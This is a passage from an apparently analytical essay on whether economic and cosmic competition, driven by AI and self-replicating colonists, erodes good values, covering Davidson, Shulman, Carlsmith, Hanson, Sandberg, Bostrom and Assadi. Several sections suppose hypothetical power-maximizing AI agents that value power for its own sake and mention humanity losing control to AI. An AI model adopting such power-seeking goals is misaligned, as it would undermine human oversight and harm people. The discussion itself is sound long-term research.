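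Davidson's other argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of most of the rest could have a far larger economy than any confined to this planet. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of these resources or only about 60%. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Without such a division, a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would catch up. But if the solar system had been divided proportionally while the leader had 90% of world output, the others could catch up in technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

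The arguments show how a small gap in growth between countries could become very large within a few years. Some of the objections to them are relevant to which kinds of country could exploit that gap. A country that outgrew its rivals would not necessarily destroy what people value, since a tolerant democracy might use its wealth well.

### Trade, diffusion and taxes

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. If AI raised the ratio of US output to everyone else's eightfold, about the increase he attributes to industrial Britain, the US share would reach about 72%. The United States and its main allies might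 not need such an increase, but by his figures they now produce only a little over 50% of world output.

No country is self-sufficient either. Semiconductors depend on specialised firms in several countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines would take others a long time to reproduce. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its majority and soon recover, and threatening to end trade might be enough to win it favourable terms. This argument holds only if the damage is roughly equal across countries. If the leader had 60% of world output and its output fell to a third while everyone else's fell to two thirds, its share would drop to about 43%.

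He finds the spread of technology a more persuasive objection. The leader has to make discoveries, but others can copy them, as Japan and China did with foreign technology in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, even though it revealed little more than how performance improved with more computing. Rivals can also hire away staff, steal files or take a robot apart.

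Trade would spread much of the technology without any theft. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn more by working with them than by ignoring them. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to convert existing factories to make advanced robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

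He thinks a government would go this far only in unusual circumstances, for example after a small group had staged a coup, or if the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. A concerted effort by the United States to outgrow every other country, including democracies, would make Americans poorer in the short run and conflict with their commitment to freedom and justice. So a regime that cares about little besides its share of power would have an advantage in outgrowing others over one with other values. This is the trade-off in Dafoe's idea of value erosion, although the regime would gain its advantage by restricting trade rather than by being more productive.

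A bloc that succeeded might also split later. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to their former allies. Members who foresee this might prefer a rule that no partner may outgrow the others. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter them if they shared an ideology, could make binding commitments to one another, or all belonged to one country whose government could stop a breakaway.

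He also asks whether American companies might collect most of the profits from production abroad and gradually buy up the factories. He doesn't discuss the obvious response, which is for host countries to tax them. If foreign-owned capital would grow 10% faster than local capital when its owners reinvested all their returns, a tax of about 9% on those returns would remove the advantage. If it would grow twice as fast, the tax would have to be 50%. But host countries might undercut one another to attract investment, and a country that depended on American AI to run its factories might not dare to raise its rates. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a government funded by taxes on AI also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Taxation might therefore preserve a country's share of resources without preserving much of what its people value.

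### Physical limits and force

Software can multiply much faster than mines, power stations and factories. Davidson guesses that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, although he thinks it could double within weeks as technology approached its limits. With yearly doublings, a type that started at 0.1% and grew 10% faster than the rest would need a century to reach half. At that pace, a takeover within decades would require an advantage several times larger, or many people switching sides.

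Davidson applies the same reasoning to a single company. It might begin with $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion. To pass that figure in nine months, before rivals caught up with its AI, the company would have to double its capital every month. If it doubled its capital every year, it would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. After publication, he added that the chance was higher than he had first thought, because better software might greatly improve AI before rivals caught up, and more capable AI could make physical capital double faster.

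Forethought's analysis sets aside military intervention, which is a serious omission. Countries that expected to become insignificant would have a strong reason to act while they still could. In the example above, the leader is only twice as large as its follower one year before T, so the follower might still have a good chance of stopping it. A nuclear-armed country like North Korea can also deter a far richer one if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Davidson has since accepted that he overlooked nuclear deterrence, but he replies that an enormous economic lead would bring a technological lead that might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons. If he is right, the idea of outgrowing the world peacefully is less convincing, since a rival that foresaw losing its deterrent would have even more reason to attack early.

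### The evidence in late 2026

The fastest of these timetables assume that AI will speed up its own development or economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assess whether this has begun in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. It could if doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms would more than double their yearly improvement. If the improvement would less than double, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

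For a rough test, they multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks, and take the last quantity to be about 6.5 on a scale derived from it. For progress to be self-sustaining, the middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% or so. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. This makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6, below the threshold of 1, so AI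 progress does not yet appear to be self-sustaining.

The estimate is very uncertain, as they stress, and the 9% has been rising. The estimate relies on widely varying reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a gain of roughly 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Even if the product passed 1, the acceleration might not last. AI could quickly improve the parts of its training that are easy to check, then be held back by the parts that aren't. Shortages of data, electricity or money for computing power could also hold it back.

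Reports that AI now does much of the work in AI laboratories therefore don't settle the question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes AI that assists researchers from AI that improves itself reliably and over a sustained period with little human direction. It describes the second as uncertain because current systems still struggle with long, complex tasks.

Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily mean faster economic growth either. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could become excellent at improving algorithms while advancing much more slowly at other work. Davidson's argument needs AI that can do nearly everything, including building the robots that build more robots. So far the effect on output looks small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity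 or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They may be poor judges of a technology that is improving this quickly, but their forecast would have to be far too low for output to start doubling every year.

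## The view that good values can hold their own

Hanson and Bostrom expect rivals focused on growth to gain ground on people who spend on music, worship or leisure, because those people have less left to invest. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued that such people could postpone that spending, competing as hard as anyone while the competition lasted and turning to what they value afterwards.

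### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose two groups earn the same yearly return, r, on everything they own. One reinvests all of it. The other spends a fraction c of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows at r − c. The growth gap is

d = r − (r − c) = c.

Spending 1% of wealth a year therefore creates a growth gap of 1% a year, whatever the return. A gap of that size reduces a share of 99.9% to 50% in 690 years. If the group reinvested everything, its share would stay at 99.9%.

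Waiting also makes the group richer in absolute terms. Compared with a group that spends 1% a year, one that spends nothing is 2.7 times as rich after a century, 20 times as rich after three centuries and about 22,000 times as rich after ten. Someone who cares about how much good music there will ever be, but not about when people hear it, has a strong reason to wait.

But the group starts losing share as soon as it starts spending. If it saves for 500 years and then spends 1% a year while its rivals keep reinvesting, its share starts to fall 500 years later but just as fast. Waiting therefore protects the group's share only if the competition eventually ends, and a group that waited forever would be hard to distinguish from the rivals it feared.

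A one-time cost does a group much less damage than a recurring one. If a group with half of all resources gives up a tenth of its wealth, its share falls to 47% and stays there.

Shulman thinks the competition would end in space. He imagines two civilisations that send out self-replicating probes, one to fill star systems with happy lives and the other only to expand as fast as possible. The first civilisation's probes must carry extra instructions for what to do after the expansion, which might increase the data on board by a billionth. Because data makes up little of a probe's mass, Shulman suggests the probes might fly slower by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years they would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more than this delay.

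The expansion of the universe limits the effect of this penalty, because it puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. In an endless universe even this penalty would be decisive, since the lag would grow with distance until the faster probes surrounded the slower ones. But once probes have claimed the last galaxy they can reach, extra speed has no value, and the patient civilisation can start to use its resources for what it values. Shulman says that if it then holds half of everything, the outcome could be half as good as if it held everything.

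An early reply to Shulman accepted the argument but pointed out how much foresight and self-control it requires. Software may be better at both than people are. Shulman notes that a probe could compare redundant copies of its instructions and correct any errors, so its goals would mutate far less often than genes do.

### Stealing a strategy

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no built-in disadvantage. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, brought the idea into debates about AI in 2019. The name comes from a mathematical proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, so the second player can't have one.

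The argument for this view relies on symmetry. Suppose hostile AI systems control 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 groups that each control 1%, and each group gathers resources exactly as the AI systems do, then each group has the same prospects as the AI systems. People should therefore expect to keep about 99% of the total.

Christiano (2013) compared two reasons for optimism in *Why might the future be good?*. Future people might bargain with one another and create a world that suits them, or people with altruistic values might use their influence to make the world good. He expected altruists to gain influence over time.

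Good values might hold their own because altruists can be more patient. People who want wealth for their own enjoyment have to spend it while they are alive, whereas someone who cares just as much about people a thousand years from now can let it grow. If selfish people spend 3% of their wealth a year and altruists spend nothing, altruists could go from owning 0.1% of all resources to half in 230 years. Their heirs would have to stay patient too, and their wealth would grow no faster than that of rivals who also reinvest everything.

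### What agreement can fix

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. But he first sets aside a different problem, negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would be under an agreement they could have made. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else, but neither dares to disarm alone.

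The same thing could happen in space. Suppose two groups each hold ten galaxies and race for another 20. Either group can burn four of its own galaxies as fuel. If both do or neither does, they split the new galaxies equally, but if only one does, it wins 16 of them. The table shows how many intact galaxies a group has at the end.

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival burns four |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 20 | 14 |
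| It burns four | 22 | 16 |

Each group gains two galaxies by burning, whatever its rival does. So both burn, and each ends up with 16 galaxies instead of 20. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about cases like this, because everyone would benefit from a binding agreement and better technology may make such agreements easier to reach.

However, a power-maximizing agent, which Carlsmith calls a "locust", would see nothing to gain from a deal to stop the waste. It might burn a whole galaxy just to reach the next one 1% faster. By contrast, an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paper clips would accept the deal, because it needs the galaxies for paper clips.

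Suppose both sides have already burned four galaxies, and burning four more would win only two. A group that wanted to use its galaxies would stop there. A power-maximizing agent might burn four more, leaving the other group with 14 galaxies instead of 16. That group could do the same, but it would give up four galaxies to win back two. A rival can therefore take territory from an equally clever and patient group.

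Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly rigged, since he chose a rival that wants the very thing an agreement would forbid. Competition may never produce such an agent, but he sees a steady pressure in that direction because valuing power for its own sake may be an advantage. Bargaining might not be hopeless, since an agent that mainly wanted a large territory might accept a guaranteed region rather than fight a war it could lose.

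### Disadvantages that come with the values

People's values can survive even if the people themselves compete poorly. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard. The parents direct the guard's work according to their values, and their children benefit. He thinks biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, but AI systems could still compete on their behalf. Even if engineers could make AI pursue any goal they chose, it might compete less successfully for some goals than for others.

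Moral constraints are one example, because an agent that refuses to lie, steal or exploit has fewer options than one that will do anything. If these constraints made a group grow 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals, its share of all resources would fall from 99.9% to half in about 3,450 years. But the constraints might not slow growth at all, since others prefer to deal with people who keep their word. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this too little evidence that no harsher system could beat them. The most competitive strategy might even require suffering or tyranny, in which case a group that adopted it would destroy the values it was trying to protect.

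Human fragility is a different kind of burden, because keeping people fed and housed costs a roughly fixed amount, which matters less as the group's wealth grows. Suppose this takes 1% of the group's wealth in the first year and the same amount each year after, while wealth earns 5%. In the long run the group has 80% of what it would otherwise have had. If it began with half of all resources, its share falls to 44% and stays there.

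Keeping people safe from attack could cost far more. Unlike digital minds, humans can't store backups of themselves, so an engineered disease has to succeed against them only once. If attackers keep spending more on such weapons, the cost of defence may grow along with the economy and never become a negligible share of it.

Groups also differ in how much they mind value drift, meaning a gradual change in what they or their successors want. A group that wants its successors to share its values has to test them or accept less ambitious changes, while a group that is content with any successor can redesign itself, copy itself and send out colonies without checking the results. Carlsmith adds that agents who don't stop to reflect may have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards.

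### Whether values and competition will decouple

Some writers expect competition to stop shaping values. Human values disappear or change partly because people die and parents can't inspect their children's minds. An AI system might be able to design successors with exactly the same values as its own. If every AI system could do this using few resources, the values that existed at that point would persist through all later growth. This would be a form of lock-in, in which values become stable for an extremely long time. It would also make Shulman's plan much easier, because nobody would lose sight of the original purpose while waiting.

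The opposing view is that keeping successors faithful to an agent's values will always put that agent at some competitive disadvantage. Current AI systems have no separate component holding their goals that an engineer could copy unchanged into a successor. Even with a perfectly copied instruction, a much cleverer successor might act quite differently. If checking a successor's values is slow or expensive, agents that mainly want powerful successors can expand faster than agents that insist on exact agreement. Similarly, colonies that broke away from their founders still spread much of the founders' language and law. One defender of this view gives it at least a 30% chance of being right.

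How quickly AI systems learn to plan far ahead may matter as much as how well they copy themselves. An agent can compete hard because it likes power, or because it understands that power now will serve something it wants later. If AI systems learn to plan ahead within a few generations, selection will have had little time to remove kindness from their goals. But if they stay short-sighted for many generations, those that simply like power will do better, and the others may be gone before they learn to plan ahead.

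### Values that competition creates

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether competition is such a threat to good values. He argued that harsh competition produced human values, because groups whose members helped one another could beat individuals who fought alone. Affection holds such groups together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to discover useful things. He thinks societies of AI systems might develop similar habits for similar reasons.

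He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has displaced all the others. When one type becomes common, other species gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. An organism also has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be the best at everything.

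Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also be able to communicate, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Suppose two honest traders gain 3 each from every deal, while a cheat gains 5 once and then both gain only 1 from each later deal because trust has gone. Honesty then gains a trader at least as much as cheating, on average, if the chance of another deal is always at least a half.

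AI could undermine several of these conditions. One system might become more powerful than all the others combined. Separate agents might merge, which would leave nobody to cooperate with. A system with enough computing power could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it, whereas people rely on general rules such as "do not steal". But AI systems might read one another's thoughts, which would make deception almost impossible. They might then cooperate far better than people do, though they would have less use for many of the values that keep people honest.

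Critics of the talk objected that agents can behave like friends without caring about each other. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but few people would see much value in a world that contained only companies. Agents who cooperate because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. Cooperation among equals also doesn't guarantee kindness to the weak, as humanity's treatment of other animals shows. These objections seem right. Human evolution shows that competition can produce good values, but not that it usually does, or that AI systems would include humans in whatever cooperation they developed.

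Carlsmith also thinks a world of power-maximizing agents might be less bleak than it sounds. The agents would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and any sufficiently intelligent and self-aware mind may be conscious. But he still finds it plausible that such a world would be very bad, so he wants to constrain competition with power-maximizing agents, even though giving anyone the power to do so is dangerous.

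Millidge is hopeful about coalitions because, if most AI systems had reasonably good values, they would have a strong reason to unite against one whose goal was to turn everything into paper clips. Coalitions work best when their members live close together and deal with one another often. At the edge of an expanding civilisation, colonists would move apart and might never meet again, so a good reputation would matter much less.

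### The race across space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models a race to colonize the stars in which nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed territory. He calls a concentration of resources, such as a star, an oasis. A small craft, or seed, lands at an oasis, builds up resources for s years and then launches new seeds towards oases x light years away. If they fly at speed v, each generation takes T = s + x/v years and the frontier advances at speed x/T.

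Many seeds fail on the way. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives, it founds N/A new colonies on average. Colonists who averaged more than one could pull ahead of the others by leaving a little sooner or aiming a little farther. The frontier therefore ends up with colonists who move as fast as they can while keeping N/A at 1, so on average only one seed from each colony survives.

A simplified version shows what it would cost to spend resources on anything else. Suppose each colony starts with enough to build one seed, its resources then grow at a rate g, and seeds fail at a constant rate m per light year. Setting N/A to 1 gives g · s = m · x, so the frontier moves at

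x/T = 1/(1/v + m/g).

If seeds fly at half the speed of light, g is 10% a year and m is 1% per light year, the frontier moves at 0.476 of the speed of light. Colonists who spend 1% of their resources each year reduce g to 9% and their speed to 0.474. After crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, they are about 1,100 years behind the frontier, and the best oases are gone.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would use what they had to chase the frontier instead of staying to build anything lasting. He assumes that colonists' values vary and that the race lasts long enough for selection to act on them. He largely leaves out coordination between colonies, which he says later research should include.

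Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* allowed for something close to what Shulman would later propose. Colonists at the frontier could leave a small fraction of their resources with people who gave up the race and stayed behind. Selection would work only weakly against colonists who did this, and those who stayed could fill the surrounding region. What happened behind the frontier would depend on what the colonists wanted to happen there. Patient people could fill much of the universe with things they value, but only if they kept up with the frontier. Hanson claims at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

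Much therefore depends on how much speed a group can gain by burning resources. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculates this for a civilisation that can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. If a fraction f of its resources goes into the ships and the rest into launching them, the ships travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The table leaves out the expansion of space and the fuel ships would need to brake.

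| Resources used per kilogram of ship | Speed, as a fraction of the speed of light | Years behind a light beam after a billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.866 | 155 million |
| 10 kg | 0.995 | 5 million |
| 100 kg | 0.99995 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 kg | 0.9999995 | 500 |

A ship that uses 100 kilograms of fuel instead of 10 is only half a per cent faster, but it arrives almost five million years earlier. If the first to arrive keeps the whole galaxy, a power-maximizing agent might gain a lot from the extra fuel.

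Dust may end this race for speed. At high enough speeds, hitting a single grain can destroy a ship, and radiation also limits how fast ships can safely travel. Once both sides have reached the highest safe speed, burning another galaxy doesn't make either of them faster. Its energy could still be used to launch more ships, each with some chance of arriving first, and Sandberg accepts that rivals at the speed limit might gamble in this way. Still, he expects the resources used for speed to be very small compared with the territory that ships could reach.

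Sandberg also gives an example in which a poorer group arrives first by delaying its launch. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources and launches at once for a target 200 light years away, which it reaches in 240 years. The other group has the remaining 20% and would need 361 years if it also launched at once. If it first spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can arrive before its rival, in as little as 214 years. But Sandberg calls the richer group's immediate launch a major strategic mistake, because it could have gathered resources too. If both groups gather first, the richer one wins, and that helps people with good values only if they start with more resources.

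Longer voyages would also help preserve values, because they require fewer stops and values could change at each one. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one flight. The most distant reachable places are about 15 billion light years away, so getting there would take at least 15,000 generations. Sandberg thinks ships could stop roughly every 300 million light years, which would reduce this to about 50 generations. If each generation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its parents' values, 99.5% of lineages would still have the original values after 50 generations, but only 22% would after 15,000.

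### Holding on to what one has

Patient people who win territory can start spending their resources only if they can keep that territory while rivals continue to grow. This requires a defensive advantage, meaning that holding resources is so much easier than seizing them that a group can safely ignore its rivals.

Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, who remained hunter-gatherers in the Bay of Bengal long after farmers had taken over most of the mainland. They didn't have to match the farmers' growth, because the sea kept the farmers away. That protection ended when the British, who had better ships, set up a penal colony there in 1858, and disease and violence killed most of the people who lived nearby. The Sentinelese, who live on a separate island, still drive off strangers with bows and arrows, but they now owe their safety largely to an Indian ban on visitors. A defensive advantage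 can disappear when a rival's technology improves, so it is more dependable once technology has stopped changing.

The smaller a group's share of resources, the greater defence's advantage over attack must be. Suppose one unit of defence can stop k units of attack. If everyone else used all their resources to attack a group with share s, the group would need to spend a fraction (1 − s)/(s · k) of its own resources on defence.

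| Group's share of all resources | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5% | cannot hold out | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1% | cannot hold out | 99% | 9.9% |

This is the worst case, since attackers would rarely unite or risk everything. But it shows why a group can't let its share of resources shrink and rely on its defences. If attackers need ten times the defender's resources to win, a group with half of all resources is well protected, but everyone else combined could defeat a group with 5%.

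The distances in space give some reason to expect a large k there. Hanson thinks an invader would have to use far more resources on the journey than it could gain, because even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with few resources. Sandberg adds that defenders could burn their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. This deters an invader that wants the resources, but it may not deter one that wants the largest share, since its share grows when a rival's resources are destroyed.

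Weapons that only destroy are harder to stop than attempts at conquest. Hanson accepts that colonists might have the resources to wreck an oasis with long-distance weapons, even if they didn't have enough to conquer it. The structures that make the best use of a star's energy might also be too large and slow to dodge an attack. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80% or so chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving power-maximizing agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of being that confident about kinds of war that have never been fought.

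The expansion of the universe may eventually protect anyone who can hold out for long enough. Toby Ord has described how it will carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, and Sandberg expects this to take about 100 billion years. After that, nobody could invade from another group of galaxies, however fast they had grown. But 100 billion years is about seven times the present age of the universe, and rivals within the same group of galaxies would still be able to reach one another. Isolation would also protect power-maximizing agents from anyone who wanted to restrain them. Sandberg warns that if civilisations separate without good rules already in place, the waste could be enormous.

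Shulman is right only if four conditions hold. Dust or some other obstacle must limit everyone to nearly the same speed before anyone can gain a decisive lead by burning more resources. Ships must cross the universe in a small number of long voyages, or copy their goals almost perfectly. Settled systems must be able to hold off attackers with far more resources while using few of their own. And people with good values must be among the first to leave, with a large share of the resources.

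Carlsmith's worry is justified if burning more resources keeps adding useful speed, or if conquest takes so few resources that patient groups can never stop arming. A defensive advantage doesn't help people who lose the race, because it protects whoever arrives first. If power-maximizing agents reached most galaxies before anyone else, that advantage would let them keep what they had taken.

Colonists who get ahead would also be hard to catch. In the email discussion *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) estimated that the cost of catching them grows roughly exponentially with their lead. He later argued that while growth and innovation near Earth are still rapid, richer and more advanced expeditions could overtake anyone who left early. Once growth and innovation slow, colonists who leave fast enough are beyond control.

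## The case for acting early

If good values slow their holders even slightly, patience alone won't keep those holders from being displaced, because their rivals can be patient too. The holders would have to change the terms of the competition. In the second half of *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that people could do this, but only by acting together.

Bostrom argues that the winners' fitness doesn't justify doing nothing. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would still be bad. He also sees no principle that stops people from resisting selection by intervening in the process that made them. But if only some people choose a eudaemonic life while others maximize their own growth, the growth-maximizers will, by assumption, gain ground. So people must either prevent the dangerous types from arising or change conditions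 so that eudaemonic agents do well.

### Preventing dangerous types from arising

Copying errors are relatively easy to prevent. Uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that almost any random change would break the machine. But new types can also arise without such errors. Two mental modules may behave unexpectedly when connected, and a person's goals may change when they gain a new ability, grow up or encounter a new idea. To prevent all such changes, a society might have to ban individual experiment, enhancement and social reorganisation, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

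He also points out that some of the dangerous types already exist. Some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure to make more. Even a perfect ban on new variants would leave these people free to multiply until they dominated. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove them, and this objection seems decisive. Prevention then has only a supporting role, in cases where it requires little sacrifice and there is a clear harm to avoid. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

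### Changing what competition rewards

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types of agent are fit. Bostrom therefore proposes shaping them so that eudaemonic agents keep some niche in which they do best. He would not eliminate all other agents, since many with no interest in eudaemonic activities would be harmless or useful, as most other species are to humans. The dangerous ones would shrink the total space in which eudaemonic agents can live.

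In his scenario of uploads that rent mental modules, this could mean banning the rentals, but a ban would be wasteful because rented modules would do many jobs best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Uploads would still rent modules for the tasks where the gain was greatest, and the authorities could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

The growth-gap formula gives an idea of how large such a tax would need to be. If a government takes a fraction c of the fast group's resources each year and gives it to everyone else, the group's share levels off at 1 − c/d, as with the transfers in section one. To hold the share at s with a growth gap of d, the tax must therefore be

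c = d · (1 − s),

and each year it moves d · s · (1 − s) of all the world's resources. At a gap of 1%, holding the share at 0.1% takes a tax of just under 1% a year, which moves 0.001% of the world's resources. Holding it at 50% takes a tax of only 0.5%, because the government has far more revenue to hand out. But the tax now moves 0.25% of the world's resources, which is 250 times as large a fraction, and the people paying it own half of everything.

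Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that markets would support eudaemonic activities enough without subsidies. An economist might object that subsidies are unnecessary because people who value these activities can pay for them, and that nobody today sees a special need to tax investment to encourage consumption.

Property may not be secure against more powerful rivals, and even perfect enforcement would do nothing about resources in space that nobody owns yet.

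The eudaemonic population may also shrink as its members or their children change their values. Bostrom suggests that "safety pacts" might help. Before installing a new ability, an upload could authorise trusted agents, or a copy of itself, to reverse the change if it altered the upload's values in a way the upload would not have approved beforehand.

His remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people each value that survival at $10,000, and a fund that would secure it would cost each of them $1,000. Everyone would be better off if everyone paid. But if each contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million, a contributor gives up $1,000 for a benefit worth one cent. So nobody pays, and eudaemonic agents disappear even though everyone wanted them to survive.

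The public-good problem applies mainly to people who care about the distant future. Those who want music and friendship for themselves will keep spending resources on both. The problem therefore better explains why people would neglect the far future than why they would abandon eudaemonic lives of their own. The other two reasons depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how well future agents can defend property or copy their values.

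### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do it

A single country could adopt these taxes and subsidies, but if they reduced its growth, it would fall behind countries without them. A country that starts with 20% of world output and has annual growth half a percentage point lower than the rest of the world would have about 5% after 300 years. Even if the country stopped selection within its borders, selection would continue between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside rivals.

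A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom even counts a widely shared moral code that includes provisions for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life alone and still step in if some development threatened its constitution. But to remain stable, it would have to prevent challengers from emerging within it, so it would need the taxes and perhaps some outright bans.

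The argument holds only if a power that falls behind eventually loses its freedom to choose. A small country that nobody can invade might keep its eudaemonic policies indefinitely, although its share of the world would still shrink.

Bostrom says little about when people should act, but he does note that a singleton could postpone wide-ranging space colonization until it had the technology to stay in control. It could then send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. Such a singleton would have to exist before the first colonists left. He thinks one could become easier to create with better surveillance or lie detection, or after a series of disasters that exposed the weaknesses of a divided world. He also points to a long-term trend towards larger political units, and warns against judging a singleton's prospects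 by current international affairs.

He doesn't recommend building a singleton now. He treats what to promote today as a separate question, partly because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. His argument puts control before expansion but gives no date for either.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi builds on Bostrom's work but considers more ways to stop an evolutionary future. In principle, any of three conditions could be enough. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could let states or other actors enforce such limits on one another without a higher authority, as countries did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A strong defensive advantage would let each group ignore its rivals. Assadi and Bostrom differ partly in terminology, since Bostrom would count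 a sufficiently stable alliance as a singleton.

None of these conditions guarantees success. A world government might never use its power well, and competition might start again inside it. But Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future if all three are missing. He turns this into a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

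On the podcast Hear This Idea, his own estimate of the lower bound was about one tenth, but he didn't give the three numbers behind it. As an illustration, the bound would be 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) if the chance of no world government were 50%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case were also 50%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage without either were 40%.

The second and third probabilities should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. If the distrust that prevented a world government also made treaties harder, the chance of no strong coordination might be 80% instead of 50%, which would raise the bound to 16%. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires a specific set of very confident beliefs. The confidence required is a little lower than that suggests, since someone who is 80% confident at each step gets a bound of 0.8%.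 However, it would be odd to stay that confident about the third condition after the first two had failed.

The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Those who accept the strategy-stealing assumption would deny this. If groups with good values can grow as fast as anyone, competition need not lead to a future they dislike. If an evolutionary future is only 60% likely without the three conditions, the illustrative 10% falls to 6%. Assadi also says to adjust the figure for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first. A 20% chance of that would reduce the 10% to 8%.

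Other considerations raise the estimate. The illustration gives a 90% chance that at least one condition holds. If people still failed to choose their future in a fifth of those cases, the total probability of failure would be 28%.

None of these figures measures the chance of a disaster, since an evolutionary future could be good. Assadi guesses that such a future would be better than nothing but worth improving on if people can do so without extreme risks. He adds that anyone multiplying these probabilities should count only irreversible futures.

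### What different measures buy

Some early measures achieve much more than others. In the table, a fast-growing group starts with 0.1% of all resources and grows 1% a year faster than the rest. If nobody intervenes, its share reaches 1% in year 231.

| Measure | Year the fast group reaches half | Its share in year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 691 | 96% |
| Halve its starting share | 760 | 92% |
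| Close the gap for the first century only | 791 | 89% |
| Halve the gap from year 691 | 691 | 82% |
| Halve the gap from year 231 | 1,150 | 32% |
| Halve the gap from the start | 1,381 | 13% |
| Close the gap for good in year 691 | 691 | 50% |
| Close the gap for good in year 231 | Never | 1% |

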